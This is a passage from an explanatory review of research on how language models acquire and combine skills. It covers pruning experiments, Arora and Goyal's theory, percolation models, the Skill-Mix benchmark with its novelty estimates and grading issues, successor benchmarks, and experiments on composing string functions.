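They also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to only predicting Python code. They estimated how much each neuron and each coordinate of the running total that passes through the layers mattered for Python. They then removed the least important ones and continued training on Python. The model returned to its original loss of about 1.3 after about 5,400 steps, with half the neurons and a fifth of the coordinates removed.

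Removing neurons and coordinates at random worked almost as well. The loss started higher but fell to 1.301 after the same amount of training. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, random pruning should have done more lasting damage.

Retraining may hide some of that damage, because it can rebuild what pruning destroyed. It probably did not rebuild everything, since the pruned models needed much less data than new models of similar size to reach the same loss. The estimates of importance agreed fairly well with the measured effect of removal for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation for coordinates was only 0.05. Choosing coordinates by these estimates was therefore close to choosing at random. Writing Python is also a broad ability that draws on many smaller skills, including English for the comments. The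 tests covered only Python, so they don't show which other abilities the pruned models lost.

The penalty helped less here than in the small networks. It made the language model easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting code, and simply pruning and retraining was more efficient.

These results may be compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who found that a tenth of a percent of a model's neurons had a large effect on language tasks and almost none on other kinds of task. A skill could rely heavily on a few neurons and slightly on thousands of others. Han and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most, while pruning depends on finding neurons that don't matter at all.

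### Units without places

Gradient clustering and pruning can disagree about whether two skills are separate, because gradient clustering compares the directions of weight changes, while pruning removes weights. Suppose a network acquires one skill by raising two weights by the same amount, and later acquires another by raising the first weight and lowering the second by that amount. The two changes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular because 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so gradient clustering would treat the skills as unrelated. But both skills depend on both weights, so pruning either weight would damage both skills.

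A skill may be spread across many weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues found some evidence of this in their addition model, where carrying stood out much more clearly along directions that combine many weights than in individual weights. Minniti and colleagues' theory explicitly allows several quanta to share weights or be in superposition. A skill can therefore be learned as a unit without having weights of its own, and a failure to prune it away cleanly is not evidence that the network learned it gradually or as part of something else.

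## A theory of why skill combinations improve with scale

Gradient clustering and pruning both look inside a network, whereas Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out what a falling loss implies for a model's behaviour. They conclude that competence on combinations of skills should grow almost as fast as competence on single skills, even for combinations that never occurred in training. Their theory inspired Skill-Mix, the benchmark that the duelling example comes from.

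### Linking texts to skills

Arora and Goyal divide all the text a model might process into pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. They imagine a graph with skills on one side and text pieces on the other, with a line joining each piece to every skill needed to understand it. To understand one of their examples, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader must work out who "they" are, recognize that "because" introduces a cause, and know something about permits and demonstrations. A line would join the text to each of these skills.

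The theory measures understanding with hypothetical multiple-choice questions added to each piece of text, such as who feared violence. A model's competence on a skill is the share of pieces joined to that skill whose questions it answers correctly. Its competence on a skill-tuple, a set of skills, is the same share among pieces joined to all of them. If a model succeeds on 90 of 100 pieces joined to both metaphor and irony, its competence on that pair is 0.9.

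A failure counts against every skill the text needs, even if the model misunderstood only one. Arora and Goyal accept this because it means they don't have to define what a skill is or what it means to combine two.

The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that every text needs k skills, drawn at random and independently of one another, whereas in the quanta theory each token needs only one. The second is that errors on the added questions closely track the model's excess loss.

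### Excess loss

No model can predict every word, because writers have a choice of what to say next. Excess loss is what remains after subtracting this unavoidable part. Arora and Goyal take their figures from a scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models,

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and 1.61 is the unavoidable part. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is about 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. Making both ten times larger lowers the loss to 1.73. That is a fall of only 7%, but it halves the excess to 0.12. It also takes about a hundred times as much computation.

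### From failed texts to weak skills

Let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. The mistakes might be spread evenly across skills or concentrated on a few. Arora and Goyal prove that random lines limit the concentration. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

kθ · D(αβ‖α) > H(θ),

where β > 1, αβ < 1 and, with logarithms to base 2,

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ),

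D(q‖α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

The proof considers any set of failed texts and any group containing a share α of the skills. By chance, about a share α of the lines from those texts should lead to that group. The probability that a larger share, αβ, leads there is roughly 2 to the power −kθD(αβ‖α)n, where n is the number of texts. There are about 2 to the power H(θ)n ways to choose the failed texts. If the condition holds, the probability multiplied by the number of choices is still close to zero, so almost certainly no set of failures is that concentrated. Because the result covers every possible pattern of mistakes, Arora and Goyal don't need to explain how training works.

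Suppose the model fails on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills. The condition then guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of no more than 31%. Without the condition, the limit would be 50%, because the average error rate across skills is 10% and at most a fifth of them can exceed five times the average. If each text needs 16 skills, the 31% limit falls to 24%. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that, at the same loss, complex text teaches skills better than simple text, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

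### From single skills to pairs

Suppose we now join the texts in random pairs and keep all their questions. Each joined text needs 2k skills, which we can regroup into k random pairs. The model fails a joined text if it fails either half, so the error rate roughly doubles.

A larger model that fails on only 5% of the original texts fails on at most 10% of the joined ones. Each joined text contains eight pairs, just as each original text contained eight skills, so by the same calculation, at least 80% of skill pairs have an error rate of no more than 31%.

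Halving the excess loss thus extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs. A second halving extends it to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. By the scaling law, each halving requires making both the model and the training set about ten times larger. The guarantee is a minimum, and a real model could do better.

If the argument pairs a metaphor from one half of a joined text with irony from the other, success shows only that the model can handle one after the other. The proof also works if both skills in each pair come from the same original text, provided k is even, but that text might still contain a metaphor in its first sentence and an unrelated ironic remark in its last. *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, sets a stricter standard by using problems that a model can't solve by applying each skill separately.

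The definition of competence also makes combinations look easy. A model's competence on metaphor, for example, is already measured on texts that need k − 1 other skills, so if all pairs of skills are about equally common, the average error rate for pairs is the same as for single skills, 10% in the first example. Scaling up is needed only to guarantee that errors don't concentrate on particular pairs.

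### More combinations than a corpus can show

With 10,000 skills, there are about 416 trillion sets of four. Suppose a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens consists of 100 billion short texts, each needing eight skills. One text contains 70 sets of four, so the corpus can contain at most 7 trillion sets, or less than 2% of the total. A model that is competent on even a tenth of the sets must therefore be competent on some that were not in its training data.

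The result depends heavily on the number of skills, which nobody knows. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* gives a version of the argument with 1,000 skills and about a trillion combinations of four. That figure counts the same four skills separately for each order they can be listed in. There are only about 41 billion distinct sets, and the corpus above could contain each of them about 170 times. With 1,000 skills, the argument works only for larger sets, such as sets of six.

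Arora and Goyal take low loss on new text as an observed fact, given by the scaling law, and derive what it implies for particular skills and tuples. They don't explain how a model manages unseen combinations. If each text really combines eight skills chosen at random from 10,000, almost every new text contains a set of eight that the model has never seen, so a low loss on new text already means that the model copes with unseen combinations.

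### If skills cluster or some combinations are harder

Arora and Goyal allow some skills to be more common than others and allow separate areas of text, such as news and mathematics, but they still assume that skills occur independently within each area. Quanta Magazine quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, as calling the theory's assumptions "not crazy by any means".

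But strong clustering of skills would undermine the counting argument. Imagine that the 10,000 skills fall into 100 groups of 100, and that each text uses skills from only one group. Only about 392 million sets of four could then occur in text, roughly one in a million of all possible sets. The corpus could contain each of these thousands of times. Sets that mix skills from different groups would never affect the loss, so a model could fail on all of them and still fit the scaling law.

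*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as forming groups, with a few common combinations and many rare ones. Wei and colleagues gave three chat models extra training on 4,000 examples. Examples that combined skills at random lowered all three models' scores on complex instructions, from 34.2 to 30.8 in Llama 3 8B. Examples that combined related skills raised the scores slightly, to 36.3 in the same model. They suggest that random combinations can produce incoherent instructions. The experiment involved a short stage of extra training, but it suggests that random sets of skills are a poor model of the tasks people write.

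The theorem still holds if some combinations are intrinsically harder, because it covers every pattern of mistakes. But its guarantee excludes a share α of the tuples without identifying them, so the model could fail completely on the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues tracked models through up to a trillion training tokens and found that composite tasks involving reversing a word usually stayed at zero accuracy. Reversing may be hard on its own, but the theory can't predict which combinations will lag.

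### Whether the questions track the loss

A model that can't tell whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence will often mispredict the words that follow, so it is plausible that errors on questions and excess loss fall together. Arora and Goyal also prove that if the excess loss at some word is ε, there is a two-option question about that word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But the question is artificial, since the model must choose which of two long lists contains the next word. They also concede that irony is hard to test with multiple-choice questions, because one of the answers explains the irony.

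Evidence from ordinary tests is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance followed a simple linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of the cases examined. The assumption concerns questions tailored to each model, so this result from fixed benchmarks doesn't refute it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found power laws linking a model's losses on different datasets, though the relationship depended on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that loss corresponds to capability when the training data stay the same, so the assumption is safest when comparing models trained on the same mixture of text. It is hard to test directly because measuring excess loss requires knowing how predictable the text is to people.

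### Separate parts

The theory leaves open whether a model uses separate parts for separate skills. Two models that fail on the same texts have the same competence on every skill and tuple, even if one has a distinct set of neurons for each skill and the other uses all its neurons for everything. Since each failure counts against every skill in the text, competence scores also can't show which skill caused the failure. Ablation could distinguish the two models, but the theory doesn't predict the result.

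### Learning as decoding

Arora and Goyal predict gradual improvement. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, use the same kind of graph to explain sudden jumps. Their idealised learner can acquire a skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text needs. For example, after learning metaphor from a text that needs only metaphor, it can learn irony from a text that needs both, which may make a third text useful. Some error-correcting codes recover missing symbols in the same way, by repeatedly solving an equation with one unknown left.

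Let c be the average number of skills per text and R the number of training texts per skill. After many passes through the texts, the share p of new texts that the learner fails to understand satisfies

p = 1 − exp(−c·exp(−cR(1 − p))).

When texts need three skills on average (c = 3), p drops sharply once there is about one text per skill. This threshold rises to about 1.5 texts per skill when c is 4, and 2.5 when c is 5. A learner that can acquire two new skills from one text needs only about 0.6 texts per skill when c is 5.

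These thresholds are far too low to describe real training directly. With 10,000 skills, 2.5 texts per skill comes to only 25,000 texts. Real models would need many more skills or many more examples of each.

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) add a layer of concepts between texts and skills. The number of concepts a model can learn grows with the model's size. They use this to derive the Chinchilla rule that model size and training data should grow in proportion. Arora and Goyal had assumed that rule. To compare their result with Chinchilla, however, Nayak and Varshney set the length of a text at 800,000 tokens, which is longer than several novels.

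They then link two skills if the training text combines them often enough. They assume that a model which can combine A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. Combining then requires only a chain of links. If each skill has m links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−mγ).

Below m = 1, the only solution is γ = 0. At m = 1.5 the group contains 58% of the skills, and at m = 3 it contains 94%. The probability of success on a task that needs four skills is at least γ⁴, which rises from 12% at m = 1.5 to 78% at m = 3. If a task draws on skills at several levels of difficulty, each level has its own threshold and accuracy levels off between them, so a plateau might come before another jump.

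The theory depends mostly on the chain assumption, which may not hold. A model that can combine metaphor with irony, and irony with a statistical argument, may still be unable to use metaphor in a statistical argument. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends this framework to models that reason at length before answering.

### Percolation in an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by training small Transformers on an artificial language. The language had 900 entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" and "stoic", divided into ten classes. An entity could in principle take any property of its own class, but the training text used only 15% of these pairings.

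The models learned grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. They learned to match entities with descriptive properties later and more gradually. If the models had only remembered pairings, they would have scored about 15%, and at most 20%. They reached 30 to 35%, so they had learned to accept some pairings they had never seen.

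Lubana and colleagues use percolation to explain why models combine skills better with scale. Percolation is the sudden appearance of a large connected cluster as a graph gains links. If a model has read about a stoic lawyer, a stoic man and a tall man, "lawyer" is connected to "tall" through "stoic" and "man". For E entities and K properties, a large cluster appears after about √(EK) random pairings. With four times as many properties, generalisation should therefore begin after twice as many training steps. The experiments matched this square-root rule.

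The same theory did not predict the timing for a harder task, putting scrambled descriptive sentences back in order. The delay grew as K^1.5, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps. Lubana and colleagues do not explain why. Their result is also about which words belong together, and knowing that lawyers can be tall is closer to inferring a fact than to combining two skills.

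### Shown and unseen combinations in a real training run

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, as it learned to add endings to invented words according to definitions in the prompt. The model could copy the invented stem after about 11 billion training tokens. It reached 70% accuracy on the first of two features after 76 billion tokens, and on the second after 338 billion.

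After about 224 billion tokens, the model reproduced half of the combinations it had been shown, but it reached the chosen threshold on held-out combinations only after 1,464 billion. Arora and Goyal's guarantee applies equally to seen and unseen combinations, so a delay this long would be surprising if their assumptions held. However, the comparison is uneven because the model had to write out the shown combinations exactly but only had to choose among four answers for the held-out ones.

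## Skill-Mix: writing text that combines randomly chosen skills

Arora and Goyal predict that larger models can handle larger sets of skills, but their theory relies on hypothetical questions that nobody can put to a real model. Yu and colleagues created Skill-Mix, a practical test of this prediction in which a model has to write something new.

### The request and the rubric

Yu and colleagues compiled 101 skills, mostly from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, pragmatics and theory of mind. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so a large model's training data almost certainly covers it. They dropped skills that occur in nearly all text, because a model might show them by accident. They also dropped skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. They then chose 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, each of which accounts for about one word in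 a million in Google's collection of scanned books. They published only ten skills and ten topics to make it harder for developers to train models for the test.

Each request combines k random skills with one random topic. The prompt defines every skill, gives an example of it, and asks for a short text on the topic that shows them all. The model can then revise its answer. The final version may have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence.

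The duelling request had four skills, and GPT-4's answer showed them as follows.

| Skill | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | The duel is a "dance with steel" |
| Folk physics (everyday knowledge of how objects behave) | Victory is as certain as "an object's fall to the ground" |
| Statistical syllogism (arguing from what is mostly true to a single case) | The speaker is nimble, "just like most others of my reputation" |
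| Self-serving bias | Only "an uneven battlefield" could explain a defeat |

An answer can earn up to k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. For most models, Yu and colleagues made 100 requests at each value of k and collected three answers to each request. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the majority verdict decided each point.

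The main score is the share of requests for which at least one of the model's three answers earned full marks. A model with an independent 30% chance of full marks on each answer would therefore score about 66%.

The researchers spot-checked the grades and compared GPT-4's grading with human grading on a small sample. Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's answers, worth 35 points in total. Their grades for each point had an average standard deviation of 0.26, and GPT-4's grade differed from their mean by an average of 0.26. GPT-4's grades were roughly as close to the group's as the members' grades were to one another. But the sample is too small to show how often GPT-4 wrongly gives full marks.

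### Scores in 2023

The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-4 gave the answer full marks. "Strict" scoring gives no credit for a skill if the answer mentions its name. Xwin, for instance, wrote about a swordsman "employing folk physics and metaphorical wit" instead of showing either. "Strict, rare skills" also leaves out 17 common skills.

| Model | Scoring | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
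|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | Strict | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | Strict, rare skills | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strict, rare skills | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Xwin-LM 70B | Original | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
| Xwin-LM 70B | Strict, rare skills | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Original | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
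| Llama 2 70B Chat | Strict, rare skills | 22 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The 17 common skills each occur in at least 5% of short passages in RedPajama, a public collection of text that imitates the training data of the first Llama models. Removing them made no clear difference to GPT-4's results when it combined up to four skills, but cut its strict score by half or more at five and six. Even at six skills, GPT-4's best answers earned an average of 5.06 of the six skill points under the original scoring, so the answers that missed full marks often came close.

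Within the Llama 2 family, scores at k = 2 rose with size, from 5% for the smallest model to 22% and 28% for the larger two, as Arora and Goyal's theory would suggest. Size mattered less across families. Falcon-180B, the largest open model in the test, scored 27% at two skills and 0% at three. Xwin had just beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test of chat models, but on Skill-Mix it did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their open models for the popular tests at the expense of general ability.

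### How many combinations a corpus could contain

To claim that GPT-4 goes beyond its training text, Yu and colleagues had to estimate how many of these combinations it could have read. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so they used RedPajama as a substitute. They drew random three-sentence passages from it and asked GPT-4 whether each passage showed a given skill or dealt with a given topic. From more than 2,000 such checks for skills and 8,000 for topics, they obtained upper limits, each with 95% confidence:

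- p_s, the average frequency of a skill once the common ones are gone, is at most 0.0144.
- p_t, the average frequency of a topic, is at most 0.0022.

RedPajama has fewer than 50 billion sentences, a number they call L. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the average number of passages that contain a particular set of k skills and a particular topic is at most

p_s^k · p_t · L.

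For k = 5 this is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.068. The corpus can therefore contain at most 6.8% of all combinations, and fewer if some occur more than once. For k = 6 the limit is about 0.1%.

Removing 17 skills leaves 84, which gives the following totals.

| | Five skills and a topic | Six skills and a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 3.1 billion | 40.6 billion |
| Most that the corpus could contain | 210 million | 40 million |
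| Combinations GPT-4 could handle, judging by its score | 370 million | 3.3 billion |
| Smallest share of those that must be new | 43% | 99% |

The last row assumes the worst case, in which GPT-4 succeeds on every combination that the corpus contains. Yu and colleagues state the result more cautiously. At least a third of the successes must be new if

α > (3/2) · p_s^k · p_t · L,

where α is the model's score. For five skills the right-hand side is about 10%, and GPT-4 scored 12%. For six skills it is about 0.15%, and GPT-4 scored 8%, so they estimate that most of its correct answers at k = 6 were new combinations. No other model passed.

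### How fragile the estimate is

Skills don't occur independently. For example, a political speech is more likely than a recipe to combine a metaphor, a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and a loaded question. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, because larger sets would have required far more computation.

Small departures from independence can break the guarantee at k = 5. Suppose that every pair of skills occurs together 10% more often than chance, and that these excesses multiply. Five skills form 10 pairs, so a set of five would occur 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as often as under independence. The limit would rise from 6.8% to about 18%, which is above GPT-4's score of 12%. Six skills form 15 pairs, but the limit would rise only from 0.1% to 0.4%. At k = 6, the guarantee would fail only if pairs occurred together about a third more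 often than chance.

Clustering can also strengthen the argument. If the same skills keep appearing together, the corpus contains fewer different combinations, so a random request would usually ask for one that the corpus lacks. However, GPT-4's successes might be concentrated on the familiar combinations. Wei and colleagues found that skills in real instructions do cluster, so comparing success on common and rare combinations would be more informative than the total number of successes.

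The guarantee also depends on the size of the corpus. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens. With the same frequencies, the guarantee for five skills would fail at just over 2.1 trillion tokens, while the guarantee for six would hold up to nearly 100 trillion.

The frequencies also come from passages of three sentences, while an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If the frequencies grew in proportion to length, the limit for five skills would rise to 38%, far above GPT-4's score. The limit for six skills would rise to 3.5%, still below its score of 8%.

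GPT-4's scores on rare skills are also uncertain. They seem to be based only on the subset of the original 100 requests that contained no common skill. Random selection would leave about 39 such requests at k = 5 and 32 at k = 6, so the scores of 12% and 8% would represent about five and three successes.

The evidence is therefore weak for five skills and much better for six. The result for six skills holds under any one of these corrections but might not hold under several together, because their effects multiply.

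### Training on pairs and triples

Most small models failed to combine three skills, which might mean that only large models can combine skills, or that small ones have had too little training in it. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct on Skill-Mix answers that GPT-4 had written, keeping only those with full marks. This left 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three.

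The training texts that combined two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, which included logic, theory of mind and everyday physics, appeared only in training texts with a single skill. Zhao and colleagues split the skills by category because a random split could have put closely related skills in both groups. They also reserved half the topics for testing.

The table gives the percentage of requests with full marks on the 48 held-out skills, under strict scoring.

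| Model | Extra training | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | One skill per text | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | One to three skills per text | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | One skill per text | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | One to three skills per text | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

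Models trained to combine two or three skills also got better at combining four or five, including skills they had never practised combining. On the 53 practised skills, Llama's score rose from 0% to 8% when combining four skills and from 0% to 3% when combining five.

The models trained on single skills serve as a control. This training raised Llama's success with one held-out skill from 46% to 87% but barely changed its scores with three or more skills. Better knowledge of the individual skills therefore can't explain most of Llama's improvement. It explains more of Mistral's, whose score with three skills rose from 8% to 20% after single-skill training.

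Llama also improved more when trained on 8,000 texts with one to three skills each than on about 10,000 texts with one or two. When the test drew on all 101 skills, it scored 30% at k = 3 and 11% at k = 4 after training on the first set, compared with 17% and 1% after training on the second.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, including ones they have not combined before. The models might have learned something narrower, such as how to fit several requirements into a few sentences. The control using single-skill texts doesn't rule this out, because those texts give no practice at it. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, and they note that the held-out skills are fairly similar to the practised ones.

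They also applied the novelty calculation to their models. For Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, the limit at k = 5 is 11%. After they added about 1,000 texts with four skills, Llama scored 16% and Mistral 23% on rare practised skills. When the test included all rare skills, both scored 6%, which is too low to guarantee any new combinations.

### Newer models and successor tests

Researchers still use Skill-Mix to study small models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on the ten published skills and found low accuracy on statistical syllogisms and modus ponens (reasoning of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). Newer scores for leading models come from successor tests that use other tasks and scales, so they can't be compared with GPT-4's scores from 2023.

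In January 2026, Wei and colleagues published one such test, SkillBench, along with a method for producing training data. They recorded which skills occur together in real instructions, then merged closely connected skills into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until they had a tree. To build a new task, their program starts from one skill and adds others that differ from it but lie in nearby branches.

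SkillBench uses this method to create AI agent tasks that may need tools such as web search. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Model | Two skills | Four skills | Six skills | Seven skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.69 | 8.84 | 8.66 | 8.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.42 | 8.08 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.87 | 7.89 | 7.59 | 6.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.24 | 4.81 | 5.24 | 4.97 |

The leading models' average scores fell only slightly between two skills and six, and somewhat more at seven. These averages give credit for partial success, whereas the main Skill-Mix score counts only perfect answers, so an average can stay high even if a model rarely gets everything right.

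Skill combinations from the tree also helped as training data. Wei and colleagues measured this with WildBench, a test of complex instructions on which scores can be negative. A model trained on 4,000 single-skill examples scored −22.8. Adding 500 two-skill examples raised the score to 23.9, and a model trained on a mixture of examples with one to six skills scored 31.5. The large jump from 500 examples may partly reflect a change in answer style, since a language model wrote the examples and GPT-4o graded the results.

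In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues, including Arora, tested newer models on chains of skills. Their benchmark, Skill²-Bench, covers 558 skills in nine domains, including mathematics, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps, and each step builds on the previous answer using a skill from a different domain than the step before. For example, a model might do a calculation and then use the result to plan a schedule.

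The researchers compared accuracy on these mixed tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that need only one skill. The table gives averages over five domains.

| Model | One skill throughout | Different skills in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

All 12 models did worse when they had to switch skills. The three leading models lost about 5 points, while Qwen3-4B lost nearly half its accuracy. He and colleagues found that models often carry over the previous step's skill and type of answer. After a geometry problem, for instance, a model asked to create a story theme answered with a short number.

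They also measured how hard it is to switch from skill a to skill b, a quantity they call skill entropy:

SkE(a,b) = (average accuracy on a and b alone + 0.1) / (accuracy when b follows a + 0.1).

If a model scores 90% and 70% on two skills alone and averages 60% when one follows the other, the value is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. A value above 1 means switching makes the task harder. Science questions were easy on their own but among the hardest to switch to or from, so a skill's difficulty doesn't predict how well it combines with others.

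Next, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on such chains with reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose from 34.4% to 58.8% when they rewarded only correct answers, and to 68.4% when they also rewarded the model for naming a sequence of skills about as hard to switch between as the correct sequence. Its creative writing score rose from 68.8% to 85.6%, although the training tasks included no creative writing. As Zhao and colleagues found with short texts, practice at combining some skills helped with others.

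In Skill²-Bench, a model can apply skills one after another, finishing a calculation before it starts on a schedule, whereas Skill-Mix may require it to combine skills in the same piece of text, such as a duellist's boast that is both a metaphor and a self-serving excuse.

### Graders, definitions and templates

Skill-Mix and its successors use models as graders, and models can grade poorly. Yu and colleagues also tried Llama 2 70B as a grader. In one case it gave a point for modus ponens while explaining that the text contained none. It gave its own answers full marks on 90% of requests with two skills, while GPT-4 gave those answers full marks on 28%. GPT-4 also slightly favored models from its own family. Both graders gave more than 90% of answers the point for making sense, while people were stricter.

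This matters especially for Zhao and colleagues, because GPT-4 both wrote their training texts and graded the results. To check the grades, they regraded the answers with Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company. For Llama 2 at three skills, training raised Claude's grades from 7% to 57% and GPT-4's from 2% to 33%. Since both graders' scores rose, favouritism by GPT-4 can't explain the improvement. But only 29% of requests earned full marks from both, so the scores depend heavily on which model grades.

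Leniency in grading partly cancels out in the novelty calculation because GPT-4 also judged how often skills occur in the corpus. If it identifies metaphors where there are none, it overestimates both the model's success and the number of skill combinations already in the corpus.

Another objection is that the prompt defines each skill and gives an example, so a model may be following instructions rather than using a skill it has learned. The definitions make Skill-Mix a poor test of whether a model knows what a statistical syllogism is. But they let it test the ability to combine skills separately, because every model receives the same help and the prompt contains no example of a combination. Llama 2 13B failed to combine three skills even after training had made it reliable at using one.

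The examples can still influence the answers. The prompt illustrates the "accident" fallacy, which applies a general rule to an exception, with the argument that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. GPT-4's answer about the Ottoman Empire included the question of whether "all men who wield knives" are essentially criminals, which moves the prompt's example to a new setting instead of presenting a new case.

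Skills may also appear side by side without interacting. The length limit makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because a semicolon can join two unrelated thoughts. One GPT-4 answer followed a remark about left-handed duellists with "yet, isn't the design of our duel arena beautiful?" A red herring is irrelevant by definition, so changing the subject can earn the point for that skill.

In the answer about the "dance with steel", the skills are more closely connected because the physics expresses how certain the victory is, whereas deleting the sentence about being nimble would not affect the rest. The rubric gives both kinds of answer equal credit. Graders could measure how much the skills interact by deleting the words that show one skill and checking whether the others still make sense.

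Even when the skills do interact, a new combination may follow a familiar template. GPT-4's published answers repeatedly express self-serving bias by having a character blame circumstances instead of their own ability. The duellist blames an uneven battlefield, a gardener blames the weather, and a seamstress blames bad lighting, "not lack of precision". In the prompt's example, a student blames poor teaching for a bad exam. A model could learn one such pattern for each skill, fill in the topic and join the results.

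Yu and colleagues can reply that this would still go beyond parroting by their definition if the combination is new. Choosing patterns that fit together and adapting them to duelling is also a form of recombination. But the novelty calculation counts sets of skills and topics, not ways of joining them, so it can't show whether a model has found a new way to join two skills.

The calculation is also harder to apply to newer models. Zhao and colleagues greatly improved two models by training them on about 14,000 texts, a tiny fraction of a modern training set. If developers now include model-written text that deliberately combines skills, RedPajama's frequencies no longer indicate which combinations a model has seen.

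## Training on combined tasks: string functions and Countdown

Yu and colleagues could only estimate which skill combinations were in GPT-4's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the skills themselves, using functions that exist only in their own training set. They then know exactly which combinations a model has been trained on.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with 25 functions that alter strings of letters, to test what models gain from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers use it widely to improve reasoning, but critics argue that it only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

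### Learning each function

The functions do things like removing vowels, reversing a string or interlacing two strings. They have meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model can't guess from the name what a function does.

Yuan and colleagues first showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the code of one function at a time and asked it to work out the output for a short string. They kept the correct solutions and trained the model on about 116,000 of them, with the code deleted from the question. The model therefore had to remember what each function does. It then faced nested problems such as

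func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))),

which it must solve from the inside out.

| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| func_2 | Removes vowels | htk |
| func_14 | Doubles every letter | hhttkk |
| func_10 | Alternates lower and upper case | hHtTkK |

The order matters, since changing the case before doubling the letters would give "hhTTkk". After learning only single functions, the model answered "hToEk". It treated func_14 as the function that alternates case, applied it to the original string and stopped.

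### Rewarding pairs of functions

For the next stage, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets. They trained the model to combine functions from one set, then tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model had already learned every function in both sets.

The model wrote 16 solutions to each practice problem and earned a reward of 1 for each correct final string. Reinforcement learning then compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely, without showing the model how to combine functions.

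For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained another copy by rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. This copy also wrote its own solutions, but the researchers discarded the wrong ones and trained it to predict the correct ones token by token. They repeated this several times.

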